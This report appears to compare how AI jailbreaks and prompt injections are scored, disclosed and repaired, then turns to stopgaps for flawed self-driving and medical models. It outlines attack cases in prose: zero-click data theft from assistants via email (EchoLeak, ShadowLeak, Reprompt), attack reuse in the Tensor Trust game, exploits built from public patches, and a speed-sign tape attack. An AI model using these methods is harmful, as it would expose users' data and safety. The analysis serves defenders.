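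Identifiers would also be less useful to scanners if customers adapt a model and rename it. A scanner that looks for the original name and version would miss the adapted model, which may still have the flaw.

### Grading a jailbreak

An identifier does not tell a developer how urgently to act. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a severity scale that scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

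| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

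The first two criteria measure what the attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers were using to devastate a power grid. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports day and night. The proposal gave no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

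The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, later released version 1.0 of a framework with four similar scores. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each score runs from zero to three, and the combined rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic adds little capability if attackers can already buy that service. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

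The Fable 5 bypass would therefore get a low rating, however easy it was to use, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same. It would get a much higher rating if the National Security Agency was right. The framework specifies what to measure, but the two sides would still have needed to agree on the result.

A jailbreak's rating can also fall without a fix. The Forum measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so if another company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the old jailbreak no longer adds much. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it means that each rating needs a date and that a lower rating isn't evidence of a fix.

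None of the Forum's four scores counts how many companies a jailbreak affects. The rival score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, does:

**Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility + 0.3 × danger of the output)**

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. If 0DIN tests five vendors, a jailbreak that works on all of them scores 2 points more than one that works on a single vendor, before counting the extra models. The score is therefore useful for deciding how many companies to warn, but it could rank a mild jailbreak that works everywhere above a dangerous one that works on a single, unusually capable model.

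### What people do with an attack they have seen

Advisories and attack logs help defenders repair a system. For a language model, they may also give attackers a complete attack to copy, because a prompt injection is just text. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured both effects in records from Tensor Trust, an online game that ran on 2023 versions of three language models.

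Each player wrote instructions telling a model to guard a virtual bank account and reply "access granted" only to someone with the right code. Other players tried to get that reply by sending the model their own text. Players could see every attack on their accounts, the model's answer, and whether the attack had worked. The study covers 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

For each attack a player received, the researchers picked up to five others that had circulated in the previous 24 hours among players with similar balances and the same model, but that this player did not receive. They then checked which texts the player used against others within a week:

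| Attack text | Share reused within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Received, and made the model reveal the code | 7.4% |
| Received, and narrowly failed | 1.0% |
| Received, and failed | 0.72% |
| Circulated, but not received | 0.03% |

Players mostly copied attacks that had worked on them, and 81% of the reuse recorded over two weeks happened within the first day. The rate of copying was still 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points higher for successful attacks than for attacks players had not received after the researchers adjusted for each text's popularity and compared uses of the same text. Popularity and wording therefore do not fully explain the gap. Players were not assigned attacks at random, so some other difference may explain part of it.

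The reuse came mainly from people who were already attacking. Compared with a failure, a success raised the chance of reuse by 17.4 percentage points among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, but by only 0.4 points among those who had made none. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six began with a text they had received. Publishing an attack may therefore produce few new attackers but give existing ones better tools. Of the attacks that tricked a model into granting access directly, 23.2% used a text that someone had earlier tried on the attacker.

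The same records helped players defend themselves. Owners returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins, but in 78% of those cases they deployed a changed defence within the week. Attacks similar to the one that broke in succeeded 52% of the time before the change and 22% after it. Their success rate against other players hardly changed, from 25% to 26%, so the attacks had not become less effective in general.

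The two rates come partly from different break-ins, because attackers did not always return both before and after a change. In the 218 cases where they did, the rate fell from 54% to 24%. The repairs were also incomplete, since the exact text used in a break-in still worked 36% of the time after the change, down from 86% before it.

In 91% of the changes to these defences, the player rewrote the model's prompt, and in another 7% switched to a different ready-made model. Nobody retrained any weights. The study is therefore better evidence about quick stopgaps than about how long it takes to repair a model or how well the repair works. Players competing for virtual money may also reuse attacks more freely than people who could face prosecution.

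Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to get the benefit of disclosure with less reuse of the attack. A security tool could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated, but withhold the attack's full text until the owner has changed the defence. It could also let the owner test the attack on the new defence without copying out the text. They have not tested these ideas, and withholding the text may slow repairs. Developers in particular need it, because the fastest filter updates described earlier start from a real example of the attack. A compromise would be to send the full text privately to every company that can fix the flaw and publish only a description.

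### When the fix gives the flaw away

A developer can disclose a flaw without publishing an advisory. In open-source software, anyone can read the code for a fix and work out what was wrong with the earlier version. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI. The researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight language model, the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. They asked the model to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything, and gave it up to 48 hours for each attempt.

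GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox now ships weekly updates, so an attacker working at that speed could have days to use the exploit before the fix arrives.

In all the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox, the published fixes were not enough on their own, and the model also used a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. They spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment, so a new attacker might pay far more than $1,000 for the first success. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing.

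The experiment is about software, and a model's weights reveal much less than a few changed lines of code, but a similar problem could arise with models. An attacker with access to both the old and new versions could send the same prompts to each and look for those that only the new one refuses. Those prompts would show roughly what the developer had repaired, and the attack might still work against customers who had stayed on the old version. Nobody knows how well this would work or what it would cost. Ament and colleagues advise software developers to keep a fix private until it is ready and then ship it quickly, and this possible attack makes their advice worth considering for models too.

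### Repair rates in commercial tests

The largest public collection of repair times for language-model applications comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. In a penetration test, specialists attack a customer's system with permission and report what they find. Cobalt then records whether the customer resolved each finding.

In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), customers had resolved 21% of the serious findings in language-model applications. The rate was 38.4% in Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026). Each was the lowest rate in its report for any type of system Cobalt tests.

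| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings resolved | 21% | 38% |
| Time to resolve them | 19 days | 36 days |
| Out of 100 serious findings, number resolved within that time | About 10 | About 19 |

The calculation in the last row treats the times as medians, meaning that half of the resolved findings took no longer than the time given. They probably are medians, although Cobalt is inconsistent about this. Its 2025 report on language models calls the 19 days a "mean time to resolve" (MTTR), but the larger report from which the figures come, *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), uses MTTR for the median, and the company's 2026 article calls both 19 and 36 days medians.

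The times cover only findings that customers resolved. If a company fixes ten easy flaws in a week and never fixes 90 hard ones, its recorded median repair time is a week at most. In both years, more than half of the serious language-model findings were still open, so a simple median for all of them could not yet be calculated. Taking 19 days as the usual time to fix a serious flaw leaves out the 79% that nobody had fixed.

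This also makes the increase from 19 to 36 days hard to interpret. Cobalt argues that customers had fixed the easy flaws first and then moved on to harder ones that required vendors' help, changes to the system's design or retraining. That fits the higher share of resolved findings, but the figures can't confirm it, because the findings in the two reports may differ in other ways.

Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) also gives a half-life, which avoids the problem by counting findings that are still open. It is the number of days an organisation takes to fix half of its findings. For high-risk findings of all kinds, the half-life is 10 days for the best tenth of organisations and 249 days for the worst tenth. A half-life for language-model findings alone would be much more useful here than the 36-day figure.

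Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), an outside analysis of Cobalt's data, reports that companies resolved 69% of serious findings across all kinds of system, in a median of 37 days. Companies thus fixed language-model flaws faster than other flaws when they fixed them at all, but they left far more of them open. Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollman, blames the low fix rate largely on flaws inside the models, which customers often cannot fix themselves. His explanation is plausible, but *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* quotes him recommending continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells.

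Many of the findings were not model flaws. The most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 language-model tests, across all severity levels, was SQL injection, at 19.4%, which a programmer can usually fix without changing the model. By 2026, prompt injection had become the most common, at 37.6%. The repair times include both kinds of flaw, so they don't measure how long it takes to repair a model's weights.

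### Dated cases

Individual cases show more clearly how long each step takes, because some researchers publish the dates when they reported a flaw and when the developer fixed it. The attacks in the first three rows made an assistant give away a user's private data. EchoLeak used an email that the victim did not have to open or click on. ShadowLeak also used an email, and worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Reprompt needed the victim to click once on a link to the personal version of Copilot. The dates come from Microsoft's advisories and from the companies that found the attacks (Aim Labs, Radware and Varonis, respectively).

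| Case | Report to developer | Stopgap | Fix | Publication | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | None announced | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About 4 months |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | None announced | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| Reprompt, Microsoft Copilot | 31 August 2025 | None announced | 13 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | 135 days |
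| WhatsApp attack, OpenAI's Atlas | January 2026 | None announced | Earlier in 2026, according to OpenAI | August 2026 | Unknown |
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | By 11 June 2026 | Suspension on 12 June | New classifier, in use from 1 July | 30 June 2026 | About 3 weeks |

Microsoft took longer than 90 days in both of its cases, and the researchers waited for the fix before publishing. If they had published on day 90, attackers would have had about six weeks to use Reprompt against the Copilot users it affected. However, the wait left those users without warning for four and a half months. In the ShadowLeak case, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August but did not mark the report as resolved until 3 September, so the researchers could not be sure of its status for about a month. Using the later date would give a repair time of 11 weeks instead of seven.

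The Fable 5 bypass had the shortest recorded time to a fix, three weeks, but the fix was a separate classifier, and the model was offline for most of that time.

None of these developers has said it changed a model's weights to fix the flaw. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. The fix could have included a new model, but changes to the surrounding software seem more likely. Copilot runs largely on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft can restrict what reaches a model and where its answers can go without retraining it. OpenAI has not explained its ShadowLeak fix in enough detail to tell whether it changed the model. It retrained the Atlas agent in December 2025, before Zenity reported the WhatsApp attack.

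The times therefore mostly describe how long large companies take to repair hosted products, where they can deliver a fix to everyone at once. A repair that needs new weights, or that has to reach devices outside the company's control, could take longer. The sample is also small and favours flaws that somebody fixed, because researchers who follow the convention often wait for the repair before they publish. Advisories would be more informative if developers always gave four dates (report, stopgap, fix and full delivery) and stated whether they changed the weights, a filter or ordinary code.

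## What vehicle makers and operators can do before the fix arrives

A car on a motorway at 70 mph covers 31 metres every second, so a person or another system has to take over from a flawed driving model, or the car has to reach a place where it can safely stop. Keeping the car away from the situations that trigger the flaw is usually better.

The options depend on who owns the cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its fleet and can change within hours where every car drives. Tesla sells its cars to the public, and owners can leave a new safety setting switched off.

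The cases with the best-documented dates come from Waymo, Tesla and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The companies had to report these dates to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. No attacker caused these failures, but a company under attack would also have to restrict, repair and update its cars, so the cases are useful for estimating how long those steps take.

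### Restricting where the cars drive

An automated driving system has an approved range of roads, speeds, weather and times of day, called its operational design domain. An operator can narrow that range without changing the model's weights.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. A flooded creek swept it away. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to avoid conditions in which they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the recall of 3,791 vehicles in May.

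The same-day response looks less quick given that another empty Waymo had already got stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The restriction also was not enough everywhere. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

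A restriction works only if the operator can recognise the dangerous conditions in advance. Weather forecasts give operators some warning of heavy rain, but they have no such warning of which road sign an attacker will alter.

Restrictions also move some of the risk elsewhere. Suppose a company makes 2,000 freeway trips a day, and a flaw causes a dangerous event on one in 20,000 of them, which is 0.1 events a day. The company bans freeway driving and sends the trips along ordinary streets, where one in 50,000 leads to a dangerous event of some other kind. The new routes produce 0.04 events a day, so the ban reduces the danger by 60%. It also makes passengers' journeys longer.

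Disabling a single feature is usually less disruptive. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla used a software update to remove a function that let some of its cars roll slowly through stop signs, and drivers lost very little. Engineers can do this only if they can separate the feature from the rest of the system, which is harder when one large network turns camera images directly into steering and braking.

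If the failures are mild, a company may reasonably leave a feature on while fixing it. NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, and found mostly low-speed bumps into gates, garage doors and parked cars, with no reported injuries. The agency closed the investigation in April 2026 after Tesla sent out several updates, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

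### Checking the camera against a map

A car can compare what its camera reads with a map, or with radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light. Radar can't read a speed limit, so the map is more useful for checking signs.

Suppose a camera misreads one sign in 10,000, and the map is out of date for one road in 100. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong at about one sign in a million. But they disagree at about 1% of signs, nearly always because the map is old, and the car needs a rule for those cases. Obeying the lower limit protects against a sign altered to show a higher one. An attacker could still alter a motorway sign to show a very low limit and make the car slow down sharply.

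Cross-checks also don't prevent bad decisions based on correct information. The Waymo cars that passed school buses in 2025 had usually detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but their software then had them proceed too early. Another sensor confirming the bus was there would not have helped.

### McAfee's speed-limit sign

In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee showed that a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign could make the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85. The cruise control accelerated, and the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely, according to Fortune (2020). Only one road in the United States, a toll road in Texas, has an 85 mph limit, so checking the camera's reading against even a crude map would have caught the error.

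McAfee told Tesla about the flaw on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye, which made the camera, on 3 October. McAfee published the attack in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* on 19 February 2020, 145 days after the first report. Fox Business' *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers* reports that both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the cars already on the road.

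The attack failed on Mobileye's latest camera, and the newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye and did not seem to read speed signs at all, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*. This protection came with new hardware, so it did not help anyone who kept a 2016 model. Without an update, such a car stays vulnerable until its owner scraps it or stops using the feature.

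Tesla could have fixed the flaw in the old cars without retraining the camera's model, for example by requiring the driver to confirm any large increase in speed. There was still a case for leaving the cars alone, because McAfee did not consider the attack a serious risk to motorists, the driver was supposed to be watching the road, and an attacker would gain little.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) found that a sign projected from a drone could fool a commercial Mobileye unit. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of production cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than tests on academic models had suggested.

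One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after reading it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign then has to prevent a correct reading during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after just one. The memory helps less against a false sign, since the car may store that too.

### Handing control to a driver

A car with a steering wheel could hand control to a person as a stopgap, but drivers need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph in non-emergency conditions. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6 seconds for drivers busy with another task.

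At that speed, a car travels 143 metres in 4.6 seconds and more than 800 in 26. Drivers also need time to regain steady control after they take the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Drivers may react faster in a real emergency, but one who grabs the wheel in a panic can easily steer too far.

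UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally requires the car to give a driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself. That would be enough for most drivers in the 2017 study, but not for the slowest.

A handover also has to start with a warning, and a flawed model may not give one. McAfee's altered sign produced an ordinary reading of 85, which would not trigger a warning. A driver who is relied on to catch such mistakes has to watch the road all the time, but drivers tend to stop doing so when the automation works well.

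### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the investigation eventually covered at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of more than 2 million vehicles, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disputed parts of NHTSA's analysis but agreed to add warnings through an online update.

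It took 28 months to establish that the cars needed an update, which takes days or weeks to send over the internet. Drivers were in theory the stopgap during that time, but their inattention was the problem NHTSA was investigating.

On 25 April 2024, 135 days after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal inquiry into whether a remedy works. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that Tesla had told the regulator of 20 crashes since the update. Some crashes are inevitable among 2 million cars, so NHTSA can learn little from that count alone. To judge the update, it would need crash rates per mile with Autopilot on from before and after the release.

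NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency found no difference in when the warnings began with the cabin camera covered. Owners also had to switch on part of the remedy themselves, including a more noticeable slowdown when Autopilot disengaged, and could easily switch it off again. In Fortune (2024), the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks how Tesla could call something a remedy if nobody had turned it on.

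The recall shows why a maker should count the cars that actually use a protection as well as the cars that received it. It concerned the warnings and controls around the driving model, so it does not show how long it takes to repair the model itself.

### Stopping without causing a crash

When no driver is available, the car has to stop by itself. How hard it brakes matters to the people behind it. Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with another following at the same speed. The second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is fairly hard:

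| Braking of the car in front | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Gap lost by the car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 15 seconds | 225 m | 3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 7.5 seconds | 113 m | 14 m |
| 6 m/s² | 5 seconds | 75 m | 45 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 30 metres. That is plenty if the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², the limit Regulation 157 normally sets for an automatic stop, but at 6 m/s² the second car hits the first. Gentle braking also carries a risk, because the car travels another 225 metres under the control of a system that may be faulty. If there is a wall 100 metres ahead, the car has to brake hard even if another car is close behind.

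Unexpected slowing does not always lead to harm. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year evaluation of 695,000 Teslas that slowed for no apparent reason, citing "low demonstrated hazard" (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Those cars had drivers who could press the accelerator, but a driverless car that stops in a motorway lane may stay there until help comes.

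A stopped car can be dangerous even on city streets. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. An operator that plans to stop its whole fleet at once therefore needs places to put the cars and people to move them.

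Moving out of traffic can be worse than stopping in it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi followed its usual routine of pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was badly injured.

### Grounding the Cruise fleet

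Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks after that crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations in every city on 26 October. It filed a recall of 950 vehicles on 7 November, 36 days after the crash, with a software update to keep a car stationary in similar circumstances. In its filing to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that without the update, a comparable collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

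At that rate, road testing would almost never reveal the flaw, and a fleet might run for months without another case. That was the best argument for leaving the cars in service. But Cruise could make that estimate only after engineers had analysed the crash, and the public had little reason to trust its assurances. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging.

Cruise grounded its fleet on 26 October, which ended the exposure before any fix was ready but was extremely expensive. Cruise never restarted its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The flaw alone does not explain that outcome, because the software repair took about five weeks at most. Cruise had also lost its permits and credibility, which an update could not restore.

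### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2025, Waymo cars began to stop for such buses but then drive on too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a regression of the kind that developers test for before a release.

Waymo's software had long included a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The system then sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus, so the older feature, which had not caused this problem before, moved the car on.

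| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet has the new release |
| 22 September | First known violation, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the behaviour and write a change |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release the change ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches all 3,067 cars in stages |
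| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo informs NHTSA of the recall |

Waymo took 56 days from the first known violation to the last car's update, the last 18 of them between the decision and full delivery. At about 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

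Temporarily restricting when the cars could operate could have prevented many of the violations. The Austin school district, which had documented 19 incidents, asked Waymo to keep its cars away during school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked in an email whether Waymo had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to CBT News, the district said Waymo refused, and Waymo did not explain why.

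Waymo's recall report gives a possible reason. The cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, and Waymo had compared its record with the rate at which human drivers pass buses illegally. Those are fair points about the risk per encounter, but buses load children at predictable times, so with the restriction Waymo would have lost a few hours of service a day in part of the city. That loss seems acceptable while the update was pending.

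Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district also counted five violations in November after Waymo told it on 5 November about software updates. Some of those violations may have involved the old software, because the update did not reach every car until 17 November.

That cannot explain the incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

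Many operators also rely on remote staff as a stopgap, but in this case the human check introduced the error. Better staff training or a clearer video feed might prevent a similar error, but retraining the driving model would not, unless the model no longer needed their help.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if the violations continued through the winter and later improvements stopped them. In that case, the exposure window would have lasted about six months instead of 56 days. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the later violations had the same cause.

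### The 2026 freeway recalls

Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how a restriction can end too early. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to closure information. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

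The earlier measures had dealt mainly with planned closures. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It started installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

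The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the recall filing on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody had been hurt, but on 11 November the California DMV banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

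Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. Its cars still run on ordinary streets, and it can keep testing on California freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban therefore hurts Waymo far less than the grounding hurt Cruise, and Waymo can still collect the data it needs for a repair. Before driverless cars can return to those freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its corrections work, a stricter condition than it set for itself in June.

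On 19 November, Waymo filed one recall for the closed lanes, with no remedy ready, and another for a failure to follow hand signals. The second recall followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. An officer had stopped the car, but when something blocked its view of the officer, it moved forward and hit another vehicle. The car needed the kind of memory that makes it harder to hide signs from production cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the hand-signal update on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

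| Flaw | First known event | Stopgap | Update complete | Time from event to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, pulling over after a collision | 2 October 2023 | Fleet grounded on 26 October | Driverless service never resumed | Not applicable |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | None announced | 17 November 2025 | 56 days |
| Waymo, construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits from 20 April and again from 19 May | 29 June 2026 | 79 days |
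| Waymo, flooded roads | 4 or 20 April 2026 | Weather and map limits from 20 April | Still in development in May 2026 | Unknown |
| Waymo, hand signals | 8 May 2026 | None announced | 6 November 2026 | 182 days |

These times come from a company that owns every car, watches its fleet closely and can install software without asking anyone. Similar incidents followed two of the three completed updates whose duration is known. The hand-signal update is too recent to judge.

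### What the rules require

American law sets deadlines for telling people about a defect but no fixed number of days for repairing it. A maker must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that one exists, and must write to owners within 60 days of that report. If the remedy isn't ready by then, the maker must still warn owners of the danger and write again when they can get the repair.

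The deadline for reporting a recall runs from the company's own decision to conduct one. Waymo decided on the construction-zone recall on 8 June 2026 and reported it on 12 June, within the limit, but the first incident had happened two months earlier. In the school-bus case, it decided on a recall 15 days after updating the last car. A recall date is therefore a poor guide to when a flaw appeared or when cars became safer.

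Regulators can treat a security flaw as a safety defect before attackers exploit it. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. They used an ordinary software flaw that could be exploited remotely. McAfee's attack required someone to alter each sign by hand, which may explain why it didn't lead to a recall.

Elsewhere, including in the European Union and Japan, makers must follow UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. It requires them to monitor their vehicles for attacks and new vulnerabilities, report to the approval authority at least once a year, and deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which it doesn't define in days. The EU applied the regulation to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024, so it doesn't cover a 2016 car.

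UN Regulation 156 requires a vehicle maker to check, before releasing a software update, whether it affects anything the authorities approved when they certified the vehicle. If it does, the maker needs a new or extended approval first, which could delay a retrained driving model while a filter or map change goes out sooner. The maker must also tell owners what an update changes. If an installation fails partway, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state, so a car whose update repeatedly fails could keep running the flawed version.

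## What hospitals and device makers can do before the fix arrives

Many medical models advise a doctor who can still do the work without them, so a hospital can often switch off a flawed model more easily than a robotaxi company can. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI devices for sale, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). A typical radiology device marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to check. Switching a model off can still harm patients, because a good one finds disease that doctors miss, and a hospital that relies on it may not have enough staff to manage without it.

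The hospital usually can't change the model's weights, but it decides how staff use the model. The maker can repair the model and is better placed to find out which inputs trigger the flaw. Between them they have six main stopgaps:

| Stopgap | Who can do it | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Maker | Staff can recognise the affected cases | Busy staff may overlook the warning |
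| Require a second reader | Hospital | The second reader does not see the model's answer | It takes up specialists' time |
| Limit the model to certain patients or scanners | Either | Tests have shown where the flaw occurs | It fails if an attacker can trigger the flaw anywhere |
| Raise the threshold for acting on the model's result | Either | The flaw causes false alarms | Staff act on fewer true alarms |
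| Return to manual work | Hospital | Staff still have the time and skill | Patients lose the tool's benefit |
| Withdraw the model | Maker | The flaw is dangerous and widespread | Every hospital loses the tool at once |

Raising a model's alert threshold can make some flaws worse. Suppose a monitoring model alerts nurses when it puts a patient's risk of sepsis above 30%. If a flaw makes the model overestimate the risk, raising the threshold to 60% will spare nurses many false alarms. But if the flaw makes it underestimate the risk, nurses would miss more cases at the higher threshold, so the hospital has to lower it instead. Lowering it helps only if the model still scores patients with sepsis higher than those without it.

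### Comparing the harms

A hypothetical hospital has to wait 60 days for a fixed model. In that time, its radiologists read 10,000 chest scans, 100 of which show cancer. They miss 15% of cancers when they work alone and 7% when they use a model that works properly. The flaw makes the model mark tumours as healthy tissue on scans from one type of scanner, which produces 20% of the total. Radiologists who trust the model miss 40% of the cancers on those scans. Reading a scan takes five minutes with the model and six without it.

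| Choice | Cancers missed | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model on every scan | 13.6 | None |
| Stop using it on every scan | 15 | 167 hours |
| Stop using it on the affected scanner | 8.6 | 33 hours |
| Do that, and add a second reader for the affected scanner | 7.1 | 233 hours |

(The last row assumes that the second reader finds half of the cancers the first one missed.)

In this example, switching the model off completely is slightly worse than leaving it on, even though the model is dangerously wrong about a fifth of the scans. Limiting it to the unaffected scanners is much better than either. The second reader would take 200 hours to find another 1.5 cancers, which may be worthwhile if the hospital has the staff.

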